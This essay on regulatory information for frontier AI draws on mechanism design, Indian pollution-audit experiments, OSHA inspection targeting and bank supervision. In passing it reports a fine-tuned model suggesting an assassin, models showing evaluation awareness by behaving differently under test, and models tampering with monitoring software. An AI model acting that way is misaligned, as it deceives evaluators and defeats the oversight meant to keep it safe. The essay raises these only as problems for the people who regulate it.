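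To judge whether the damage curve has such a cliff, a regulator has to know how skilled the thieves are, what rival models already let them do, and how well likely victims could defend themselves. This is system-level knowledge. Knowledge of the cost curve's slope is local, because the slope depends on how one developer's engineers would tighten their own safeguards. Weitzman adds, citing Hayek, that even the engineers closest to production couldn't say in advance what every level of output would cost. They would find out the cost of the level the regulator had ordered by trying to reach it.

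Prices work better when there are many firms, because errors about their costs partly cancel out and the firms with the lowest costs produce most of the output. In the steep example, four similar firms with unrelated costs would raise Δ from −2 to 0.25, enough to favour a price. If the correlation between their costs were 0.8, Δ would still be −1.55. Frontier developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs are probably correlated. Weitzman's result also requires that one firm's output can substitute for another's, but strong security at three developers doesn't make up for a fourth whose weights are easy to steal.

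Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that a regulator need not choose a single price. It could publish a schedule that sets the tax at each level of a harmful activity equal to the harm it expects from that level. A firm that minimises its own costs plus the tax would then also minimise the sum of its costs and the expected harm. The regulator needs to know only the expected harm, not the firm's costs. A fixed limit is an extreme version of such a schedule, with no tax up to the limit and a prohibitive one above it.

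This seems to let a regulator manage with system-level knowledge alone. A tax also avoids some of the bankruptcy problem. If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm, the annual tax would be $5 billion, which a company with $500 billion could pay. But somebody has to estimate that chance, and an estimate ten times too low would make the tax ten times too low. Shavell (2011) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that liability doesn't have this weakness, because the court only has to measure harm that has already happened.

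A regulator also has to measure whatever it taxes. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, where it would be hard to record how much pollutant seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check that a mine has installed the right equipment. Nobody can measure the catastrophic risk from an AI model, and training compute, which is easy to measure, is only a rough guide to it. Checking a developer's precautions is therefore probably more practical than taxing its risk.

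### What it costs to make a firm reveal its type

In economics, a firm's type is the private information that distinguishes it from other firms. A regulator can sometimes learn a firm's type by offering a menu of contracts and seeing which one the firm picks, a method called screening. In 1982, David Baron and Roger Myerson published the classic model, in which the regulator doesn't know a monopolist's costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later extended the approach to regulators who can observe a firm's accounts but not how hard it tried to keep costs down.

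A small example shows how much a regulator loses by not knowing a firm's costs. Suppose q units of safety effort are worth 20q − q² to the public. The firm's cost is either 4q or 8q, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The regulator pays the firm for its effort and wants to maximize the public value minus the payment. The firm refuses any contract on which it would lose money.

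If the regulator knew the cost, it would pay exactly that, leaving the firm no profit. With the low cost, it would maximise 20q − q² − 4q, which peaks where 16 − 2q = 0, so q = 8. The effort is worth 96 and costs 32, for a net value of 64. With the high cost, the peak is where 12 − 2q = 0, so q = 6. The effort is worth 84 and costs 48, for a net value of 36. The two net values average 50.

A regulator that doesn't know a firm's cost can't simply offer both contracts, because a low-cost firm would choose the one meant for the high-cost firm, collect 48 for six units that cost it only 24, and keep the other 24. To get the low-cost firm to choose its own contract, the regulator has to let it earn as much as it would by pretending to have high costs. That profit, called an information rent, equals the cost difference of 4 multiplied by the effort the regulator asks of a high-cost firm.

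The regulator can reduce the rent by asking the high-cost firm for less. Each unit of effort it asks of the high-cost firm adds 4 to the low-cost firm's rent. Since the two types are equally likely, the public keeps the most on average when 12 − 2q − 4 = 0, so q = 4. The low-cost firm still supplies 8 units and receives 48, which is its cost of 32 plus a rent of 16, and the public keeps 48. The high-cost firm supplies 4 units for 32, and the public keeps 32. On average, the public keeps 40.

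| What the regulator offers | Low-cost firm supplies | High-cost firm supplies | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right contract for each type, knowing the cost | 8 units for 32 | 6 units for 48 | 50 |
| The best menu without that knowledge | 8 units for 48 | 4 units for 32 | 40 |
| A menu that keeps effort at 8 and 6 | 8 units for 56 | 6 units for 48 | 38 |
| One contract for everybody | 6 units for 48 | 6 units for 48 | 36 |
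| A contract only a low-cost firm accepts | 8 units for 32 | Nothing | 32 |

Learning the firm's type is therefore worth at most 10 to the regulator, so it shouldn't pay an auditor more than that, even one who always reports honestly. Experiments suggest that many auditors don't. Of the 10, 8 is the expected rent and 2 is the value of the effort that the high-cost firm no longer supplies. The rent counts as a loss only because this regulator cares about the public's money and gives no weight to the firm's profit. If it valued both equally, it could keep effort at 8 and 6 and lose nothing.

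System-level knowledge can recover part of the 10 that the regulator loses by not knowing the firm's cost. Suppose the regulator compares several developers, and the comparison correctly indicates whether this firm's cost is low or high four times in five. After a low-cost indication, the regulator's best choice is a single offer of 32 for 8 units, which is worth 51.2 on average. After a high-cost indication, it can safely ask the high-cost firm for 5.5 units, and the menu is worth 37 on average. The average across the two indications is 44.1, so a fairly reliable comparison recovers about two-fifths of the loss.

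Regulators don't normally pay AI developers to be safe, but they can offer quicker approval, lighter reporting or government contracts. A developer with cheap safeguards would still gain by claiming they were expensive. Under the best menu, the regulator accepts less safety from a high-cost firm to save money on a low-cost one. If the public's benefit dropped sharply below 6 units, the saving wouldn't justify the lost safety, and the regulator should keep the requirement at 6 and accept the larger rent.

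Screening becomes harder when the regulator sets new terms every year. Kaplow and Shavell note that a firm will behave strategically if it expects today's choice to affect tomorrow's tax, and the same problem arises with menus. A low-cost firm that reveals its costs this year can expect no rent next year. If it poses as a high-cost firm and the regulator believes it, the regulator will offer it 48 for six units next year, and the firm will keep 24 as rent.

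### When firms disclose bad news

Sometimes a regulator can learn a firm's type without paying any rent. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that a seller may disclose even bad news if buyers can check what it says. Suppose developers' models score anywhere from 0 to 100 on a safety test, with every score equally likely. A developer may keep its score secret but can't lie about it. If the regulator assumes that a silent developer has the average score of 50, everyone above 50 will disclose their scores. The regulator then realises that the silent developers average 25, so those between 25 and 50 disclose theirs too. This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has reason to disclose it.

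The argument fails if the regulator can't verify claims, because every developer would then announce 100 and the regulator would learn nothing. A penalty for false statements, such as New York's, can replace direct verification, but only if officials have a reasonable chance of discovering the lie. Partial verification is also not enough, because an official may confirm three good results without knowing that the company ran ten tests and left out the other seven.

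Disclosure also becomes incomplete when a silent developer might simply have no result to report. Suppose half of all developers have never run the test and can't prove that they haven't. A developer with a poor score can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. The process stops when the regulator treats silence as a score of about 41, and every developer that scored lower keeps quiet. If everyone must run the test, developers can no longer use this excuse, so a duty to test can produce more disclosure than a duty to report whatever the company knows.

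### Which rules a regulator can enforce by testing

Even an honest test covers only a finite number of cases, so a bad model may pass by luck and a good one may fail. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out which rules a regulator can enforce with such tests when it sees only a model's outputs. In the paper's model, an AI provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. The licence uses the provider's test results to set the highest price it may charge, up to a ceiling. The regulator tries to design the menu so that every non-compliant provider expects to earn no more than the fee, and so stays out, while every compliant provider can find a licence that should earn it a profit.

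Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant patterns of test results is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. The set must be convex because a mixture's expected earnings are the weighted average of what its parts would earn. If neither part can recover the fee on any licence, no mixture of them can. A menu that keeps out both models therefore keeps out all their mixtures, including any that comply with the rule.

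Ordinary checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires 75 percent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95 percent for the first group and 60 percent for the second, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that sends each question to one of them at random scores 77.5 percent for both groups and passes. This may be acceptable for accuracy, since each group gets better service on average, but it is not acceptable for dangerous capabilities. If one model refuses to help with cyberattacks and the other refuses to help with pathogens, an attacker who gets a random model each time has about a 97 percent chance of reaching the one that doesn't refuse their request within five tries.

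A regulator can close the loophole by also banning every mixture of banned models, but that excludes some providers that comply with the original rule. It can instead set a threshold on an average, which always satisfies the condition, but an average can hide a serious weakness in one area.

The theorem leads to practical licences based on statistical tests. A non-compliant provider's chance of passing must not exceed the fee divided by the most a licence can earn. In one experiment, models had to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. The fee was 15 and the maximum earnings were 250, so a non-compliant provider could have at most a 6 percent chance of passing. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appeared over water, so a model trained in the usual way often relied on the background. That model never earned back its fee, while one trained to depend less on the background earned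 the maximum.

A frontier developer has far more to gain. If its fee were $10 million and its licence could earn $10 billion, a non-compliant model's chance of passing would have to be 0.1 percent or less for the fee to deter the developer from submitting it. A test that strict needs many samples to avoid rejecting good models too. Detecting rare failures also takes many samples, since 3,000 clean results rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

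The result also depends on how providers and their models behave. Singh and colleagues assume that providers are rational, seek to maximise expected profit and know for certain how their models perform. The main method for building licences from repeated tests also requires independent samples from the same source. Frontier models can violate that requirement through evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a probable test and may behave differently. The small image classifiers in the bird experiment could not recognise tests.

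### Firms that do not know their own type

The main limit of screening models is that they assume the firm knows its own type, which frontier developers often don't. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, write that developers can't be sure what goals their AI agents are pursuing, even when they chose the training rewards. They cite a language model that researchers had trained to put security flaws into code. When a user complained about their spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin, which nobody had trained it to do.

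*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) puts the developer in the position a regulator usually occupies. The developer doesn't know the AI's bias, only a probability distribution over what it might be. It can be fairly confident that a model is well aligned on average and still be very unsure about the particular model it has built.

A firm's ignorance doesn't always hurt the regulator. If the firm in the screening example didn't know its cost either, it would accept a contract based on the average cost of 6 per unit. As long as the firm couldn't withdraw once it learned its cost, the regulator would buy 7 units for 42 and get a net value of 49, almost as much as with full knowledge. The public lost 10 in the original example because the firm knew its cost and the regulator didn't.

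Ignorance about harm is much more dangerous. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe will choose the contract meant for safe developers, disclose its good test results and readily accept heavy liability. The regulator can infer only the developer's beliefs from these choices, even with a better menu of contracts. Liability gives the developer a reason to investigate, but only up to the value of the assets it could lose. A penalty for concealing known dangers can discourage investigation, because a developer that never looks for dangers has none to conceal. To prevent this, the regulator has to require particular tests, so it needs enough technical knowledge of its own to decide which tests are worth running.

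## Field experiments with inspectors and auditors

Economic models can show what honest information would be worth to a regulator, but not how often a regulator gets it. Two experiments with factories in India and a study of American workplaces give some evidence on that question, although the hazards they covered are much easier to measure than those of AI.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

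In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm to measure its pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, couldn't serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

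Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. A lottery put 233 of 473 plants under a reformed system for two years and left the rest under the old one. At the reformed plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half 52,500.

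The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system and found that the audits there were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Auditors also seem to have overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, probably because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one.

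Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better firms. Some false reporting continued. At the reformed plants, 39 percent of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

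The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings nearly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

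The number of plants within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report, made most of the pollution cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face a serious penalty, whatever its auditor reported.

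The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but every reformed plant's auditor became eligible at the same time. Two years is also too short to know whether the college staff would eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines in January 2015 that included random assignment of auditors, fixed or pooled fees and random checks.

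### Knowing which sites to inspect

Accurate measurements help less if inspectors take them at the wrong plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment with the same regulator, which doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants. The extra inspections had surprisingly little effect. Among plants outside the audit reform, the share of readings within the limits rose from about 61 to 65 percent, a difference barely distinguishable from chance.

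The researchers attribute this result to poor targeting. When inspectors could choose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those they expected to be dirtiest. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants with the most reason to fear the regulator's penalties. The evidence is against another possible explanation, that officials ignored the extra reports. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which reports came from plants with extra inspections, and they responded to similar readings in similar ways.

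The researchers used the experiment to estimate a model of how officials choose which plants to inspect and how plants respond. In the model, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure depends on the assumption that officials choose visits to reduce pollution as much as they can, but an official looking for bribes might also visit the dirtiest plants most often.

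The inspectors seem to have had local knowledge missing from the regulator's measurements. In their *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, Duflo and colleagues (2018) looked at plants without extra inspections and compared visits with their own pollution readings, which the regulator never saw. Over the next year, officials visited plants at five or more times the limit about 0.67 more times than similar plants within it. The average was 1.4 visits. The general relationship between pollution and visits barely changed after controlling for the regulator's own recent readings.

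Some of what the inspectors knew may have been tacit, such as an experienced inspector's sense that a plant is badly run. But it could also have come from neighbours' complaints, which a clerk could have written down and passed on. The experiment can't separate the two, so it is stronger evidence that inspectors know things the measurements miss than that their knowledge can't be recorded.

The paper also concludes that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. In the supplement's simulations, a regulator that can detect few of the differences between plants does best by returning repeatedly to the handful that look worst. With better information, it would visit more plants, including moderately dirty ones that could clean up cheaply. A regulator that visits one plant ten times a year may therefore be doing so because it knows little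 about the others.

American workplace inspectors have an even harder choice, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers about 8 million workplaces and, with state agencies, can visit less than 1 percent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). No inspector could know them all, so OSHA needs system-level data to choose among them. One OSHA programme concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates and assigned some of its inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used those random inspections to estimate what each visit achieved and whether OSHA could have chosen its targets better.

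Without random assignment, it would have been hard to tell whether inspections reduce injuries. OSHA targets dangerous workplaces, so the ones it inspects may have more injuries than others even if inspections work well. Comparing each workplace before and after a visit would overstate the effect of inspections, because a workplace inspected after an unusually bad year would probably have had a better one next anyway. When a lottery decides which of two similar groups gets inspected, any later difference between them beyond chance comes from the inspections. Johnson and colleagues found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction from the about 27 that a typical workplace in the programme would otherwise have had.

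They then used machine learning to estimate how this benefit varied with a workplace's characteristics. An inspection can prevent more injuries at a less dangerous site. If it would prevent 2 percent of 100 expected injuries at one factory and 15 percent of 40 at another, it would prevent two at the first and six at the second. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. This helps agencies that have never inspected at random, because they can forecast injuries from ordinary records but would need something like a lottery to learn how many injuries a visit prevents.

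OSHA did not try either rule, so these figures are estimates of what would have happened. They also come from workplaces that were in the lottery, and others might respond differently. Johnson and colleagues examine that problem in their online appendix, along with the accuracy of employers' reported injury rates. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, they nevertheless recommend that OSHA adopt the method.

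Any method that relies on employers' own figures is vulnerable to false reporting. A University of Pennsylvania researcher, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, warned that targeting inspections by injury rates alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully with the rules. It can also miss some dangerous firms, which have low rates because they report inaccurately or because their hazards haven't yet hurt anyone badly. The researcher's team proposed looking for other warning signs as well, such as financial trouble and breaches of other regulations.

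In the Gujarat experiment, officials' choices did better than a lottery, while in the American study, a statistical model did better than OSHA's existing way of choosing. Neither study compared experienced inspectors with a good statistical model, so they don't show which is better, and a regulator could use both. The model would also need honestly reported data. Gujarat's old audit reports would have been poor training data because they overstated compliance, listing 93 percent of boilers as within the particle limit.

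### Applying the results to a few AI developers

The result about auditors transfers best because it depends on who hires the auditor and hardly at all on what the auditor measures. If a frontier developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues believe all third-party audit markets have this problem, and in every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly. They thought auditors in a market with only a few firms might protect their reputations more carefully, but pointed out that recent American experience showed this wasn't enough.

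A regulator could randomly assign evaluators to AI developers and pay them from a common fund. It probably shouldn't reassign them every year, since an evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

Repeating a test may be easier with an AI model than with a factory, because a factory's smoke varies from day to day, while a model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them. A second team with the same version, tools and settings can rerun the test to check whether the first team invented its results or left out the bad ones. But rerunning a test doesn't show whether the test was any good. Gujarat had a legal limit for particles and a standard way to measure them. There is no equally settled measure of how much a model would help someone make a pathogen,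 so two honest evaluators could agree and both be wrong.

Surprise inspections are also harder to achieve with AI models. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day, so the colleges visited unannounced. A model with evaluation awareness might detect a test even if nobody had told the developer about it.

Honest evaluations would also do less good if nobody could act on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution when their regulator, which could close them, began receiving accurate reports. The EU AI Office can fine developers, so accurate reports to it could have a similar effect. CAISI has no such power, so a developer might carry on after a bad result.

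If there are only five or six companies, a regulator with enough staff can visit them all, but it still has to decide which models, training runs and safeguards to examine at each one. In Gujarat, random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections that officials chose themselves, which is a reason to let officials follow their suspicions. AI officials' suspicions are less likely to be good at first. Gujarat's inspectors could also tell at once from a pollution reading whether they had picked the right plant, while an official who suspects that a safeguard is weak may never find out. It would be sensible to keep a minority of checks random to find problems that officials had not suspected.

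OSHA's method transfers least well to AI developers. There are only 20 ways to choose three of six developers for inspection, so even if all three did better afterwards than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) instead compared workplaces just above and just below an OSHA injury-rate cutoff, above which inspections were more likely. AI laws have cutoffs too, such as New York's threshold for training compute, but too few developers are close to them for a similar comparison.

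Regulators also have no record of AI catastrophes like OSHA's record of injuries, so they would have to count lesser events, such as misbehaviour that a company's monitoring software catches. A developer that monitors its models carefully would then report more incidents than one that barely monitors them, and a regulator that chose its targets by incident count would spend its time at the more careful company.

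Random assignment would work better inside a company, where there are many more things to compare. For example, developers' models carry out large numbers of coding tasks, and outside reviewers could examine a random sample to see which kinds of misbehaviour the monitoring software misses. Repeating this at several developers would show whether they share a weakness. The sample would reveal common failures but could easily miss a very rare one. The regulator would have to draw the sample itself from a complete set of records, because a developer that picked the tasks could leave out the embarrassing ones.

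## Studies of bank supervision and the proposal to supervise AI developers in the same way

Supervision is regulation by officials who have broad rights to demand information and discretion over what to examine and how to respond. Teams of officials supervise the largest American banks all year and can ask for almost any internal document, whereas Gujarat's inspectors visited an ordinary plant once or twice a year. Economists have studied the effects of supervision on banks in some detail, and several writers now propose it for frontier AI developers.

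### What bank supervisors do

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) describes supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which then supervised 12 of the 16 financial firms that the Federal Reserve considered largest and most complex. In 2014 each of these firms had its own team of 9 to 21 people, with an average of 13. On average, another nine people who specialized in particular risks, such as bad loans or faulty financial models, worked on each firm.

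The teams receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports from inside the firm and can request any other report it produces. They are especially interested in reports to senior managers and the board, which show what the decision-makers knew. Nobody could read all of this closely, so they mostly look for changes. They also meet the firm's staff regularly, from the chief executive down. A supervisor might ask several people, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", because inconsistent answers, which written reports would not show, can point to a problem.

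If something looks wrong, the team can start a deeper examination. The team compares the firm's practices with the firm's own guidelines, the regulations or what other firms do, and may test individual transactions. Supervisors mainly check whether the firm has sound ways of managing its risks, and leave the managing to the firm. When they find a weakness, they usually write to the board in confidence and require it to fix the problem. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest firms in the New York district received about 1,500 of these demands and only about 20 formal actions, which the Federal Reserve usually makes public. The ordinary demands resolved by the end of that period had taken firms 1.4 years on average. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, so an AI supervisor would need to work faster.

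### Whether supervisors know more than markets

*Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) tested whether supervisors' confidential assessments of large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, predicted later changes in performance better than stock and bond markets did. Supervisors generally did worse than either market, except when they had recently inspected the company on site. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had some information that would have helped the other. Inside access therefore seems to have given supervisors real knowledge that soon went out of date.

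An AI supervisor's knowledge would probably go out of date sooner than a bank supervisor's, because AI developers change their models and safeguards so often. Share prices would be a poor substitute for this knowledge, because they don't reflect most of the harm to outsiders.

More recent evidence is more favorable to supervisors. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used confidential records of more than 200,000 American bank examinations between 2000 and 2023. Supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 30 percent of banks rated 5 failed within the next three years, compared with 6 percent of those rated 4 and almost none of those rated 1 or 2. Silicon Valley Bank, which was rated 2 before it failed in 2023, was a rare exception.

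These figures slightly overstate how well supervisors predict bank failures, because supervisors usually decide when to close a bank and their ratings partly predict their own decisions. Supervisors were very good at recognising banks that were about to fail, but less good at spotting those that would get into trouble years later. Simple measures from banks' accounts predicted these later failures better than the ratings did.

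Examinations also made banks' accounts more accurate. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of lowering the equity it had previously reported, and only a 2 percent chance of raising it. Some banks might have made these corrections anyway, but examiners must have caused at least some of them. Among banks that federal and state examiners took turns examining, revisions were more common after the federal visits, even though the banks knew that both were coming.

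### What happens when banks get more or less supervision

Like OSHA's inspectors, bank supervisors spend the most time where they expect trouble, which makes their effect hard to measure. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, addressed this problem by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. The districts still have the boundaries drawn after a 1913 law, and officials in each one concentrate on its largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank holding company in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $26 billion bank is therefore likely to get much more attention in St Louis than in New York.

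Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 confirm that a district's top banks, roughly the largest five, received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar banks in other districts that weren't among the largest there. The more heavily supervised banks had a 15 to 25 percent lower share of bad loans, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. Their growth and profits weren't noticeably lower. The estimates imply that earnings are 9 to 10 percent less volatile when supervisory hours are 20 percent higher.

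Matching can't remove every other difference between banks. For example, a bank that dominates a small district may face weaker competition. The very largest banks, which are the most like frontier developers in size and complexity, drop out of the comparison because no bank in another district resembles them. Researchers also can't tell from the hours which part of the supervisors' work made the difference.

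Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used a cleaner natural experiment, in which supervisors left for reasons unrelated to the lenders they supervised. In September 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations (mainly home lenders) in Texas, Arkansas and three nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervision staff resigned rather than move, leaving two field supervisors for almost 500 lenders. Supervision didn't return to normal for about two years, although federally chartered lenders still had to follow the same rules as those elsewhere.

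Kandrac and Schlusche compared how federally chartered lenders inside and outside the district changed after the move. By the end of 1985, those that had lost their supervisors had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by over 7 percentage points more than the others. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. The region depended on oil, whose price was falling, but lenders in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute roughly 24 extra failures, costing the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion, to the loss of supervision.

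The lenders used accounting devices to inflate their reported capital, the funds that absorb losses. Their reported ratio of capital to assets rose slightly compared with that of lenders elsewhere, but without those devices it fell by about one percentage point. A regulator that relied on their filings would have thought the lenders were getting safer. AI developers have even more room to present themselves well, since they choose many of the measures they report.

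The episode shows how much a regulator can lose when a few dozen people leave, a danger for any agency with a small group of AI specialists. Because it compares normal supervision with almost none, it can't show whether a team of 13 should grow to 20.

Strict supervision has drawbacks too. Correia and colleagues studied smaller banks where federal and state examiners take turns, and where the federal ones tend to be stricter. Chance largely determined which examiner a bank got early in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that got a federal examiner recognised more losses, paid out less in dividends and were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, when the average chance of failure was 3.4 percent. Supervisors closed the failing ones about a year sooner, and these failures cost the deposit insurance fund less. But strictly supervised banks also lent less, even in categories with few defaults.

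### What supervisors missed before 2008

Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors concentrated on whether each bank was sound and paid too little attention to how banks could damage one another. Many banks had invested in similar mortgages. When prices fell, a bank could protect itself by selling, but its sales pushed prices down further and weakened other banks that held the same assets. Supervisors knew individual banks well but lacked system-level knowledge, so a team could approve of one bank's plan to sell without noticing that a dozen others had the same plan.

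One response was the stress test, in which supervisors describe a hypothetical severe recession and estimate how much each large bank would lose and whether it would have enough capital left. Since every bank faces the same recession, officials can compare the results and see where losses would be concentrated across the industry. The Federal Reserve built an annual review of capital around this method, and by 2015 the review covered 31 firms. If the Federal Reserve objected to a firm's capital plan, it could restrict the firm's dividends and share buybacks.

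After the crisis, the Federal Reserve also made horizontal reviews, which compare several firms, a much larger part of its supervision. One such programme, dating from 1977, covers large loans that several lenders share, so examiners can check whether each lender treats the same loan in the same way. In 2011 the New York Fed reorganised its staff, attached more risk specialists to particular firms and put more emphasis on comparing firms. People with the same speciality on different teams began to meet, usually every week. By 2014, according to Eisenbach and colleagues, about half of the teams' work involved several firms.

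A horizontal review would suit frontier AI well. Officials could ask every developer how it would notice if a model tampered with the software that monitors it, then compare the answers and test the weakest. They could also run a rough stress test by asking what each company would do if someone stole its best model. Officials would have to judge which of the resulting plans were good enough, whereas a bank's stress test produces an amount of capital that they can compare with a minimum.

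### Proposals for AI developers

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues for supervising developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Because supervision gives officials real power with, at times, little accountability, he would use it only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. He argues that supervising these developers meets all three conditions. The supervisors he proposes could prohibit or delay a model's deployment, order changes to the model, or reverse its deployment.

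Later supporters want supervision to be dedicated and continuous, as it is for the largest banks. A dedicated team would learn one developer in depth. Continuous access would let the team act between releases, when the company may already be using a powerful new model for its own research. This access would also make cheating harder, since a company can prepare for a yearly report but not for every question an official might ask. The company and the officials would both have a reason to cooperate, because a company that hid something could expect a more intrusive investigation, and officials who made pointless demands would get less help next time.

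Such a team would begin with the developer's own risk management and might see alerts from its monitoring software and records of what its models had done. If a safety result was surprising, the team could repeat the test. It wouldn't have to work in the company's offices every day. It might go there to examine a model's weights, however, because keeping a second copy elsewhere would give thieves another target. Outside assessors have tried embedded assessments, in which they had access similar to an employee's but lacked a supervisor's legal powers.

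A law would also have to say which companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it should cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, whatever the size of their models. They argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that spent time reasoning before it answered and beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed that year. Officials would also find it hard to decide what to count, such as failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data, and companies would have a reason to count in whatever way kept them under the limit.

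A spending threshold is easier for officials to apply, because companies already keep accounts that auditors can check. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect five to ten American firms to be at the frontier. Covering the whole company would let officials look at risks that don't come from a single model, such as sabotage by an employee or the theft of a secret training method. But the threshold would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what the covered companies would have to do. A law could require these companies only to file reports, or it could put them under supervisors like those Wills describes.

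### How far the comparison with banking holds

Supervising frontier AI would be affordable, as it is for large banks, because there are few companies and a failure could do enormous damage. If each of six developers had as many officials as the average large firm in New York, a team of 13 plus nine specialists, they would need 132 people in total. The New York Fed's supervision group alone had about 675 staff in 2014. Finding 132 people who understand frontier models would be difficult, but the expense would be small compared with the possible harm.

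The comparison with bank supervision is weaker on measurement. Bank supervisors argue about particular loans, but they broadly agree that bad loans and thin capital are dangerous, and economists could test supervision by counting bank failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge considerable disagreement about how to measure the risks of frontier AI, which casts doubt on whether AI supervision meets Wills's condition that it could succeed.

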